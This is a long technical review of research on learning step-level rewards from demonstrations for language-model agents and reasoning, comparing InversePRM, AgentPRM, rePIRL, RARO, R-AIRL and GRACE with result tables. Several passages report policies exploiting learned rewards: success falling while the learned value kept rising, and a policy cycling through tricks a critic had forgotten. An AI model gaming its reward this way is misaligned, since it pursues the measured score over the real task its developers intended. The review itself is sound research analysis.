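If only the ranking matters, the value model could learn rankings directly. Choudhury tested this with AgentPRM by training the value model on pairs of turns from the same situation whose estimated values differed by at least a set margin. Success rates were similar to those with the ordinary loss. However, the ranking model had far less data, because only situations that recurred could supply pairs. The test therefore doesn't show which loss would be better with equal data.

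### Results on ALFWorld

The expert was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Choudhury and Sodhi trained with a variant of DAgger in *Better than Your Teacher* (2024). The model attempted tasks, and GPT-4o rewrote its turns in the failed attempts. GPT-4o could see information hidden from the model, including where the objects were and which actions were best, but was told not to reveal it. One round of these corrections raised the model's success rate from 65.7% to 91.0%. Without the hidden information, GPT-4o also solved 65.7% of the tasks.

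Choudhury sampled 10,000 demonstrations from this expert, about three for each training task. The test set had 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, each with a limit of 30 actions. (Some captions give 136, but the percentages fit 134.) The standard error in the table is √(p(1 − p)/134), where p is the success rate.

| Agent | Success | Tasks solved | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% | 122 | 2.5 |
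| SFT on the expert's demonstrations | 63.4% | 85 | 4.2 |
| Starting agent for both methods | 64.9% | 87 | 4.1 |
| InversePRM, round 1 | 82.8% | 111 | 3.3 |
| InversePRM, round 2 | 86.6% | 116 | 2.9 |
| AgentPRM, round 1 | 73.9% | 99 | 3.8 |
| AgentPRM, round 2 | 85.8% | 115 | 3.0 |
| AgentPRM, round 3 | 88.1% | 118 | 2.8 |

In the first round, InversePRM leads by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 5.0, which is suggestive but could be chance. Its second-round lead is a single task, and AgentPRM's third round is two tasks ahead of InversePRM's second, differences too small to mean anything. The standard errors reflect only the choice of test tasks, and each score appears to come from one training run. In the studies described earlier, GRPO's results on ALFWorld varied between runs by 3.6 to 7.8 points, so even the first-round lead needs replication.

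Demonstrations probably reduce the exploration needed early in training, and training on outcomes alone catches up once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. InversePRM gets examples of good turns from the start, while AgentPRM has to find a good turn by chance before it can learn that the turn is good.

The first-round lead was also uneven across task types. On the 17 tasks that require finding and placing two objects, InversePRM solved six after one round, the same number as the starting agent, while AgentPRM solved ten and the expert solved 16. InversePRM made its gains on simpler kinds of task. One would expect the opposite if inferred values were most useful for long tasks, but 17 tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

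It's unclear how much data the demonstrations saved, because the description of AgentPRM's setup gives 10,000 rollouts per round but the comparison with InversePRM gives 70,000. InversePRM used 10,000 demonstrations and a pool of 10,000 rollouts, so it needed either a seventh of AgentPRM's rollouts or about the same number. Neither count includes the attempts and GPT-4o corrections used to make the expert.

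#### The missing outcome-only agent

InversePRM's 23-point lead over SFT is much larger than the sampling error. Choudhury's explanation is that SFT agents struggle to recover after they leave the expert's path, while InversePRM lets the agent practise in the environment. But any method that includes such practice has this advantage, with or without inferred rewards, so a large gain over SFT is weak evidence that an inferred reward helps. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, for example, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld by SFT on a stronger model's trajectories. Further training by GRPO, using only final scores, raised its average success rate from 38.6% to 74.3%.

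The SFT result is also surprisingly low. After training on ten thousand demonstrations from an expert that solves 91% of tasks, the student did no better than the starting agent. The student is smaller than the expert and may be unable to copy it closely, but the SFT run may also have been poorly tuned.

AgentPRM doesn't replace the missing outcome-only baseline either. It learns from outcomes, but it turns them into a value for each turn before the agent trains on them. The study therefore compares two sources of turn-level values, and an outcome-only method such as GRPO might have done better or worse than both. AgentPRM also had no access to the 10,000 expert demonstrations that InversePRM used. The study doesn't include an agent trained on the same demonstrations with SFT and then on outcomes alone.

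#### Choosing among candidate turns

The inferred values were more useful for training than for selecting turns at test time. Training on values from the first value model raised the starting agent's success rate from 64.9% to 82.8%, while best-of-N selection with that model raised it only to 69.0%. Selection brought the trained agent to 88.0%. In AgentPRM, selection among 16 candidates similarly added 3 points to the starting agent and 10 to the first-round agent. One likely reason is that a weak agent seldom writes a good candidate for the value model to select.

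### Training too long on a learned value

A value model is accurate only for turns like those in its training data, and an agent that trains on its scores for long enough will find turns that the model overrates. Choudhury measured this in AgentPRM with a value model trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the average learned reward on validation data kept rising.

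It helped to stop when success levelled off and to retrain the value model on the new agent's attempts, as AgentPRM does in each round. Training several value models on different parts of the data didn't help. They were meant to disagree when the agent began exploiting one of them, but all their scores kept going up.

This is a bigger problem for InversePRM, although the published test covers only AgentPRM. InversePRM is meant for tasks without outcome scores, where nobody can see the success rate falling. Its algorithm also ends by returning the agent that does best on a validation set. If "best" means the highest success rate, the method needs outcome scores to choose that agent, even though it trains without them.

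Too few rollouts can make the values harmful from the beginning. In another AgentPRM run with 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury steadied the training by mixing in the advantages of a reference agent μ that solved 65% of tasks:

target = (1 − α)Q(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a)

With α = 0.5, the success rate rose steadily to 82%, well above the reference agent's level. The paper calls this "process reward shaping", but it can change which turn ranks highest, so it isn't potential shaping. The reference agent's values came from 70,000 rollouts, and this extra data may explain much of the improvement.

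### Starting from the expert's states

Demonstrations show both which situations a competent agent gets into and what it does there. Choudhury tested the value of the situations alone by changing one thing in AgentPRM's first round. The agent practised writing turns in situations taken half from the expert's attempts and half from its own. The starting agent and the value model stayed the same, so the scores still came from outcomes and the agent never copied an expert turn. The peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%, almost the same as InversePRM's 82.8%.

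This suggests that part of the benefit of demonstrations comes from where training starts, and that getting it may not require inferring a reward. The agent also improved without an expert. It was prompted to think of a strategy and try different possibilities, then trained on the resulting turns with that instruction removed, which raised the peak to 84%. AgentPRM's first round seems to have been slow largely because the agent didn't explore enough. However, each of these gains is again less than two and a half standard errors.

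Theory supports starting from expert states. Swamy and colleagues proved that the number of interactions ordinary IRL needs can grow as |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the task, because the agent may have to search blindly for the one sequence that earns a reward. Their alternative trains the last step first, from states the expert reached just before the end, and then works backward one step at a time. The number of interactions then grows only as a power of T, so doubling the length of the task multiplies it by about 16 instead of squaring it.

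An agent trained only from expert states gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so its shortfall can grow as T², as with SFT in the worst case. Swamy and colleagues therefore recommended mixing expert starts with ordinary ones, and the half-and-half split in the AgentPRM experiment follows that advice.

Two studies from 2026 tested starting the agent from states in expert trajectories, with the final score as the only reward, and got conflicting results. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) began training near the end of a successful reference trajectory and moved the start earlier each time the agent became reliable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this alone reached 68.8% on WebShop, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. Adding a later phase that started from the beginning of each task raised it to 74.7%. The full method, which also gives separate credit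 for reaching a promising state and for finishing from there, reached 80.2% on WebShop and 90.1% on ALFWorld. The GRPO figure comes from Feng and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on ALFWorld. They started the agent at the beginning and at up to three later points along each teacher trajectory. The agent scored 52.6%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO from the beginning alone. Most of their experiments are single runs, but an 11-point loss is hard to attribute to chance. The mixture of starts may explain the loss. If a trajectory supplies three later starts, only one in four training problems begins where the test does, so the agent gets little practice at the early search for an object. Du and colleagues worked back to the original start before they finished, and Choudhury kept half of the agent's own situations.

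Also training the agent directly on the teacher's earlier turns raised the score to 70.3%, still below the 74.3% for SFT followed by GRPO. The simplest way of combining demonstrations with outcomes therefore had the better average in this study. The comparison doesn't include an inferred reward.

### Later uses of expert turns

Few later agent studies have followed InversePRM in inferring a value from demonstrations. Most use the expert's turns more directly. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards each step for its similarity to the expert's action, calculated as twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of the two actions. The score excludes the model's private reasoning, so the model can reason in its own way. However, the measure is fixed, so a different action that works just as well gets a low score. *MENTOR* (2025) is less strict. It rewards a student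 for choosing tools similar to those in a teacher's trajectories, without requiring it to follow the teacher's steps exactly.

Another approach tests what other actions would have led to, which demonstrations don't show. Agent Early Experience, which *State2State* (2026) uses as a baseline, replays an expert's path up to some turn and tries several other actions in copies of the environment. A language model compares the results and explains why the expert's action was better. The agent then learns by SFT to write the explanation followed by the action. However, the explanation always favours the expert, even if an alternative worked equally well.

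Other work on scoring turns has moved away from demonstrations. The turn-level methods in *From Reasoning to Agentic* include SWEET-RL, whose critic is given information hidden from the agent, and TARL, which uses a language model to judge each turn. Wu and colleagues' rePIRL still infers step rewards from expert trajectories, but for reasoning problems, where there is no outside environment to restart and a program can often check the answer.

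## Reasoning experiments against verified outcomes

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so researchers can directly compare a reward inferred from demonstrations with the true outcome reward. The studies on these problems also include a baseline that most of the agent experiments lack: SFT on the demonstrations followed by a modern outcome-only method.

In written reasoning, no environment responds to the model's actions. A model can easily restart from any line, whereas an agent can't undo some of its mistakes, such as buying the wrong item. Results about how efficiently a method learns, or how well a model recovers from errors, therefore don't apply to agents. Results about whether demonstrations contain useful information that final scores lack are more likely to apply.

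### Adding a token reward to the outcome

Wu and colleagues tested rePIRL, the maximum-entropy method with importance weights, on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models. They sampled 7,000 problems each in mathematics and programming, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four expert solutions to each problem. Training repeats these steps for each batch of problems:

1. The policy writes four attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers.
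2. The correct attempts join Claude's solutions in the expert set.
3. A reward model that scores every token learns to give the expert set a higher average score than the failed attempts, which carry the importance weights.
4. RLOO, the close relative of GRPO, updates the policy using the outcome reward plus a small multiple of the token reward.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming ones, in percent.

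| Training | Mathematics, 3B | Coding, 3B | Mathematics, 4B | Coding, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on Claude's solutions | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| SFT, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. In mathematics, it beats RLOO by 1.8 points with the 3B model and 3.2 with the 4B model. (The paper's text gives the first lead as 2.8, but its table gives 1.8.)

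SFT followed by RLOO used the same demonstrations as rePIRL but did worse than RLOO alone, because SFT left both models below their starting scores. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 hard problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved. SFT on R1's written solutions cut the model's average from 24.6 to 16.3, and outcome-only training afterwards raised it only to 17.4.

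These results suggest that expert solutions can be useful for learning a reward even when training a small model to copy them would harm it. But that harm also makes SFT followed by RLOO an easy baseline to beat. A developer who saw the SFT scores would have trained more gently, picked different solutions or skipped SFT. RLOO alone is the stronger baseline, although it doesn't use Claude's solutions.

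#### How solid the gains are

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the mathematics average. The 3B model solved three of them after training with rePIRL and one after RLOO. That two-problem difference accounts for about three-quarters of rePIRL's lead in that average. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.5 points. The untrained model had also solved three AIME problems, so rePIRL avoided a loss there but made no gain. With the 4B model, rePIRL's lead is broader, averaging 2.5 points without AIME.

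Those scores come from a single attempt at each problem, with the model always choosing its most likely token. Wu and colleagues also sampled 16 attempts per problem, which gives a steadier estimate. With this sampling, the lead over RLOO shrank to 0.7 points for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 4B model. Neither set of results includes the spread between training runs, so leads of this size could be due to chance.

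The coding gains look more robust. With the 3B model, the token reward added 3.8 points to PPO, 3.1 to GRPO and 3.6 to RLOO. Most of the lead over RLOO came from LeetCode, where it was 6.1 points for both models, compared with 0.9 and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench. But coding training started from the model already trained on mathematics. If each method continued from its own mathematics model, the coding gap includes any advantage rePIRL had gained from mathematics training.

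rePIRL also used more computation. Mathematics training took 13.3 hours for the 3B model, compared with 9 for RLOO, so RLOO could have trained for almost half as long again in the same time.

#### What the reward model learned from

The main runs weight the outcome reward at 1 and the token reward at 0.05 for the 3B model or 0.1 for the 4B model. The token reward could still have a large influence if it is summed over a solution. At a weight of 0.05, 1,000 tokens that earn 0.1 each would contribute 5 points, while a correct answer contributes 1. Because these runs use both rewards, they test what the token reward adds to the outcome reward, not whether it can replace it.

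The result is harder to interpret because the expert set includes the policy's own correct attempts, so the reward model learns from the answer checker as well as from Claude. It could learn to tell correct attempts from failed ones without using Claude's solutions, much as PRIME does without an expert. When Wu and colleagues kept the correct attempts out of the expert set, the 3B model's mathematics average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as RLOO's.

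Most of that fall also comes from two AIME problems, so it's no more reliable than the original gain and doesn't establish that Claude's solutions added nothing by themselves. With 16 attempts per problem, rePIRL beat PRIME by 1.7 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 4B model. This is weak evidence that the demonstrations helped, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

The size of the reward model seems to matter. The 3B policy averaged 31.8 on mathematics with a 1.5B reward model, only 0.1 above RLOO, and the 4B policy averaged 38.7 with a 1.7B reward model, only 0.3 above RLOO. If judging solutions were much simpler than writing them, a smaller reward model should have been enough. The result fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that token scores are about as hard to learn as the policy itself.

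#### Training on the token reward alone

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the outcome from the policy's reward and trained on the token reward alone. The 3B model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 46.0% to 59.6%. RLOO, which trains on outcomes, reached 63.6%, so the token reward produced about three-quarters of the gain from outcomes.

They also froze a reward model that had trained alongside the 4B policy, then used it to train a fresh copy of the 4B model on different problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained on outcomes. This run also penalised answers in the wrong format to limit reward hacking. The experiment shows that a learned reward can be reused on new problems without a checker. It doesn't show that demonstrations alone are enough to learn the reward, because the frozen model had already learned from checked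 attempts during its own training.

The token reward had its clearest advantage on problems that the untrained 4B model failed to solve. RLOO's accuracy stayed low for a long time, as expected when almost every attempt fails. With the token reward, accuracy rose earlier and ended higher. The main runs had excluded problems that the model solved less than 20% or more than 80% of the time, so they tested rePIRL where outcomes were already informative. Step rewards should help most on hard problems, but this comparison isn't equal either, because the reward model contained information from Claude's solutions and earlier outcomes, while RLOO had almost nothing but failed attempts to learn from.

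### Replacing the checker with a critic

rePIRL wasn't the first method to combine an inferred step reward with outcomes for reasoning. *AIRL-S* (2025) had already joined AIRL to GRPO, and Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, point out that it also used correctness twice, to filter the reasoning it learned from and as part of the policy's reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) separates methods that add a discriminator to a checker from those that use one instead of a checker. Only the second kind shows how far demonstrations can go without outcomes.

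Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced a method of this kind called RARO. It has no step rewards. A single language model plays two roles, a policy that reasons and then answers, and a critic that compares two answers to the same question. One answer comes from the expert and the other from the policy. The critic doesn't see the policy's reasoning, and it must pick out the expert's answer or declare a tie:

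| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

On the mathematics tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic that is right with probability p earns p on average by choosing an answer, so it does better to declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. If the policy gives the same answer as the expert, the critic can't distinguish them, and the policy earns 0.6 from the tie. If the policy's answer is wrong and the critic identifies it, the policy earns nothing. In these two cases, the policy's reward works much like an outcome reward. But if the critic can't determine which of two different answers is right, it should also declare a tie, and the wrong answer earns as much as a correct one.

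Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems. All figures are accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how much of outcome-only training's improvement RARO achieved.

| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Outcomes only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 94% |
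| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 60% |

On Countdown, the 3.3-point gap between RARO and outcome-only training is about one and a half standard errors, so the two could be equally good. On DeepMath, RARO is clearly behind at every size, by 9.6, 6.7 and 8.7 points. A plausible explanation is that the critic can check a Countdown answer with a little arithmetic, but often has to solve a DeepMath problem to tell which of two answers is correct.

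The DeepMath "demonstrations" contain no expert reasoning, because Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions and kept only the final answers, which the checker also uses. Both methods therefore had the same information, but the checker was given the reference answer labelled as such, while the critic had to infer which answer it was. This makes DeepMath a good test of how much is lost without a checker, but it shows little about what an expert's reasoning could add. SFT did so badly because copying bare answers gives the model no practice in reasoning.

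RARO relies on several stabilising features. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers that the critic trains on, accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than SFT. The policy had learned to cycle through tricks the critic had forgotten. InversePRM's growing pool of old attempts guards against the same problem. Showing the critic one answer at a time, without the expert's answer for comparison, reduced accuracy to 36.9%, and removing the tie option reduced it to 38.6%.

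Extra attempts at test time didn't close the gap. The 7B model reached 68.4% on DeepMath with 16 attempts per problem and the critic choosing between them in a knockout tournament. The outcome-trained model reached 76.9% with 16 attempts, but Cai and colleagues describe its selection as using the correct answers, which would give it an unfair advantage.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a method for learning from expert reasoning scored 1.2 to 3.2 points lower than outcome-only training on grade-school word problems.

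#### Larger judges

A critic can do better if it is more capable than the policy it trains. Bou and colleagues used a separate language model as the critic and varied its size. The critic receives a question and one answer, without a reference answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the policy's only reward for a properly formatted answer. As in RARO, the critic never receives the reasoning, and the reward covers the whole answer.

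The three tasks with checkable answers were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression in a small program, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The figures are again percentages.

| Task | Outcomes only | Smaller judge | Larger judge | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic program | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 44.9 |
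| Molecular formula | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) | 94.5 |

With a large enough judge, the learned reward matched outcome-only training on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. But the judge-trained policies also trained for longer. Bou and colleagues reported each run's best score on the held-out problems, so a longer run had more chances to record a high score. On the first two tasks, reference answers therefore seem able to replace a checker, but they require a larger judge and more training.

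The molecular formula result suggests how a learned reward could work better than one based on the true outcome. An outcome reward gives the same score to a formula that is wrong by one hydrogen atom and one that is far off, so a group of answers that all fail provides no signal. The judge can give the near miss a higher score, and Bou and colleagues found that many more groups produced nonzero advantages with it. Partial credit for complete answers therefore provided one of the main benefits usually attributed to rewarding individual steps.

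SFT still beat both kinds of reinforcement learning on that task by a wide margin, but it was almost useless for multiplication. The potential gain from a learned reward depends heavily on whether the model can learn the answers by copying.

### Paying the same reward by token or all at once

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewarding steps. rePIRL changes the information in the reward as well as its timing, and RARO has no step rewards. Li, Vu and colleagues tested this effect more directly in *Beyond Imitation*, using their token reward that compares the fine-tuned model with its half-trained copy. Their training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, gives this reward at every token, while a second version gives the same total once, at the end of the response.

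Suppose a three-token response receives token rewards of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. If the total is given at the end, every token has a return of 0.5. If each token is rewarded separately, the returns are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, because each token's return includes only its own reward and later ones. A token's two returns differ by the sum of the rewards for earlier tokens. That sum doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next, so subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. In this experiment, rewarding each token separately should therefore help only by reducing noise, apart from side effects of the practical training algorithm.

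The models trained on 100,000 prompts with expert responses from Open-Orca, a general instruction-following dataset. GPT-4o then compared their responses with those of the SFT model on three benchmarks. The table shows the average of the three win rates, and 50% means the model did no better than SFT.

| Model | Reward at the end | Reward at every token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 61.9% | 2.3 |
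| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 57.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.7% | 64.1% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 60.3% | 12.4 |

For three of the four models, the reward itself produced most of the gain over SFT, and assigning it per token added only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Mistral, however, did slightly worse than SFT when trained on the end-of-response reward. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that token rewards help most when the starting model fits the demonstrations poorly. But all four models used the same training settings, which may have suited the noisier end-of-response reward badly on Mistral.

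For the other three models, subtracting the half-trained model mattered more than the timing. With the plain log-probability as the reward, average win rates fell to between 42.5% and 49.2%, below SFT for all four models, as expected from the bias towards short responses. Leaving the state values in the reward also lowered average win rates by 2.1 to 7.7 points, probably because the estimated values add noise.

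This ablation is the cleanest comparison of token and end-of-response rewards, but it relies on GPT-4o's preferences rather than verified outcomes. It also uses ordinary answers to instructions, whereas a long agent task would have more steps and probably more noise for token rewards to remove.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test on mathematics, using a fixed measure of similarity to the expert's text as its reward. It compared rewards for a correct final answer, for similarity to the expert's whole solution, and for similarity at each step, all on the same 1,000 hard problems. The reported averages were 24.5, 25.9 and 27.6, although the individual scores for the step reward average 26.9. Much of the improvement disappears with 32 sampled attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 11.1% with the final-answer reward to 13.2% with the step reward, but it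 fell slightly on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

The step version also gave the model the expert's earlier steps in each training example and asked for the next one, whereas the other two versions gave it only the problem. The same study's R³ baseline also started from partial expert solutions but rewarded only the final answer. It averaged 26.6, so starting from partial solutions may explain most of the gain credited to the step reward.

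## Direct tests of the inferred reward

An agent can improve for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of its step rewards, such as extra practice or a better starting point, so the reward itself must be tested directly. Researchers can insert an error into a good solution and check whether the score drops at that step, or read the reward if it is written as code. They can also train an agent on the reward for a long time and check whether its success rate keeps rising with the score.

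### R-AIRL: a critic for written reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar ran several direct tests of an inferred reward in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts AIRL to written reasoning. A discriminator, which they call a critic, estimates the probability D that each token belongs to a good solution, given the text before it. The token's reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL.

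An ordinary discriminator learns to tell the expert's text from the model's, and it could do that from writing style alone. R-AIRL makes this harder by putting both writers on both sides:

| Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|
| Expert solutions | Expert solutions with planted errors |
| The model's solutions that reach the expert's answer | The model's solutions that reach a different answer |

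On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a program planted the errors by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For the other two datasets, MedReason (medical exam questions) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects), ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that led to wrong options.

The critic has three versions. The sparse version trains only on the last token of each solution, the interval version on every fifteenth token, and the dense version on every token. Each token the critic doesn't train on takes the score of the next token it does train on.

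In all three versions, including the dense one, R-AIRL averages the rewards over the whole solution and uses that average as the score in GRPO, so every token gets the same advantage. Suppose a 45-token solution has interval scores of 2, 2 and −1 because it goes wrong near the end. The average is 1, so the faulty ending gets the same credit as the correct opening. The study therefore varies how the critic learns, but doesn't test whether rewarding separate steps helps the policy.

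The dense critic's scores are also closer to state values than to step rewards. Its labels apply to whole solutions, so every token of a failed solution counts as bad, including correct steps before the mistake. For any opening, the critic's best prediction is the fraction of good solutions among training solutions with that opening. The change in score when a step is added reflects that step's quality.

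#### Training on the critic

The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out problems. The last column comes from training on the true outcome reward.

| Dataset and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
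| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings. Picking the best of three after the fact gives R-AIRL an advantage, but the sparse version alone also beats SFT in seven. The dense version does so in only four. Fanconi and colleagues count the sparse version as the best of the three in seven settings, but it is best in six according to the figures above, because the paper gives two different scores for the dense version on MedReason with Qwen2.5-7B.

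The large gains are all on GSM8K, where the best version of R-AIRL leads SFT by 14 to 16 points. In the other four wins, the lead is 1.7 to 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The outcome reward beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine settings, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's poor results to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. On MMLU-Pro, they saw the learned reward rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, and this happened more often with the denser critics.

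#### Where the critic's knowledge comes from

R-AIRL is meant for tasks with no answer checker, but its labels depend on whether the model's answer matches the expert's. On these benchmarks the expert's answer is normally correct, so this comparison is nearly equivalent to using a checker. The study also used accuracy on validation problems to choose which saved version of each model to test.

In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 56% with the answer comparison and 31% without it. Adding planted errors left accuracy at 56% to 58%. Most of the training benefit in this experiment therefore came from the outcome signal, and demonstrations without that signal made a poor reward.

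The planted errors did make the critic better at judging solutions. A standard measure of this is the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. That chance was 62% without the answer comparison, 77% with it, and up to 85% when planted errors were also added.

#### Ranking solutions

A reward can also help choose between finished solutions. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and critic. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the weakest policy, which had reached 38.4% on GSM8K after training with the dense critic. Ranking raised its accuracy to 55.7%, still well below a single attempt by the SFT model. For the sparse policy with the same base model, ranking raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.8%.

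Taking the most common answer from several attempts is simpler and needs no reward model. The table shows the gain over a single attempt for the Qwen2.5-7B SFT model on GSM8K, using the sparse critic.

| Attempts per problem | Highest reward | Most common answer | Vote weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6.0 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| 5 | +9.9 | +10.9 | +12.3 |
| 16 | +11.3 | +15.6 | +16.4 |

The critic helps most when there are very few attempts to vote on. With 16 attempts, it improves on plain voting by less than a point.

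The critics also worked on unfamiliar data. Critics built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B ranked solutions that Qwen2.5-7B had written, including solutions to problems from datasets the critics hadn't trained on. All 18 combinations of critic and test dataset beat random choice. However, four of the results for critics trained on MedReason are identical to those for critics trained on the test dataset, which looks like a copying error. The other eight tests on unfamiliar datasets show gains of 3.0 to 10.1 points, so there is evidence for transfer even without the suspicious figures.

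#### Locating errors

The most direct test of step quality used a correct GSM8K solution with a single error inserted and the final answer left unchanged. The critic scored each token, and the largest drop in score between neighbouring tokens served as the predicted location of the error.

The interval critic built on Llama3.1-8B guessed the location of the error to within seven tokens in 86.1% of solutions, compared with 56% for random guessing. The dense critics passed a harder test, with guesses that fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of solutions, compared with 11% or 12% by chance.

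This is good evidence that a critic can learn to locate errors within a solution from labels on whole solutions. But the planted errors were changed operators and numbers, much like those the critic had trained on. The paper gives only individual examples of errors that models make naturally.

Locating errors well didn't make a critic good for training, either. The dense Llama critic came within one token of the error most often, at 66%, but the policy it trained on GSM8K scored below SFT. R-AIRL's averaging removes the error's location from the policy's training signal, so it is unclear how the policy would perform if each step received its own credit.

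### GRACE: a reward written as code

A neural critic can be tested only by feeding it examples. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as a Python program, which a person can read. The program takes a state and returns a number. The search for a good program works as follows:

1. The language model reads expert trajectories and writes an initial set of reward programs.
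2. Each program gets a fitness score based on AIRL's discriminator objective. Fitness is high when expert states earn high rewards and states from other trajectories earn low ones.
3. The search picks programs at random, favouring those with high fitness. It shows the language model each program's code with examples of states it scored badly, and the model writes a corrected version.
4. The fittest programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 rounds.
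5. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program. Its attempts join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The last step, like fresh rollouts in GAIL, exposes behaviour that earns a high reward without matching the expert's. The tests below on language-conditioned tasks and phone apps didn't use this step.

#### Results in BabyAI

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues compared agents trained on GRACE's rewards with agents trained by GAIL and by PPO on the true reward, which is paid only on success. GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. These are some of the success rates:

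| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door given its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
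| One agent for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did better than the true reward on seven of the 20 individual tasks, equally well on nine and worse on four. It never did worse than GAIL. Its biggest gains over the true reward probably come from partial credit, since GRACE's programs can reward the agent for getting closer to its target.

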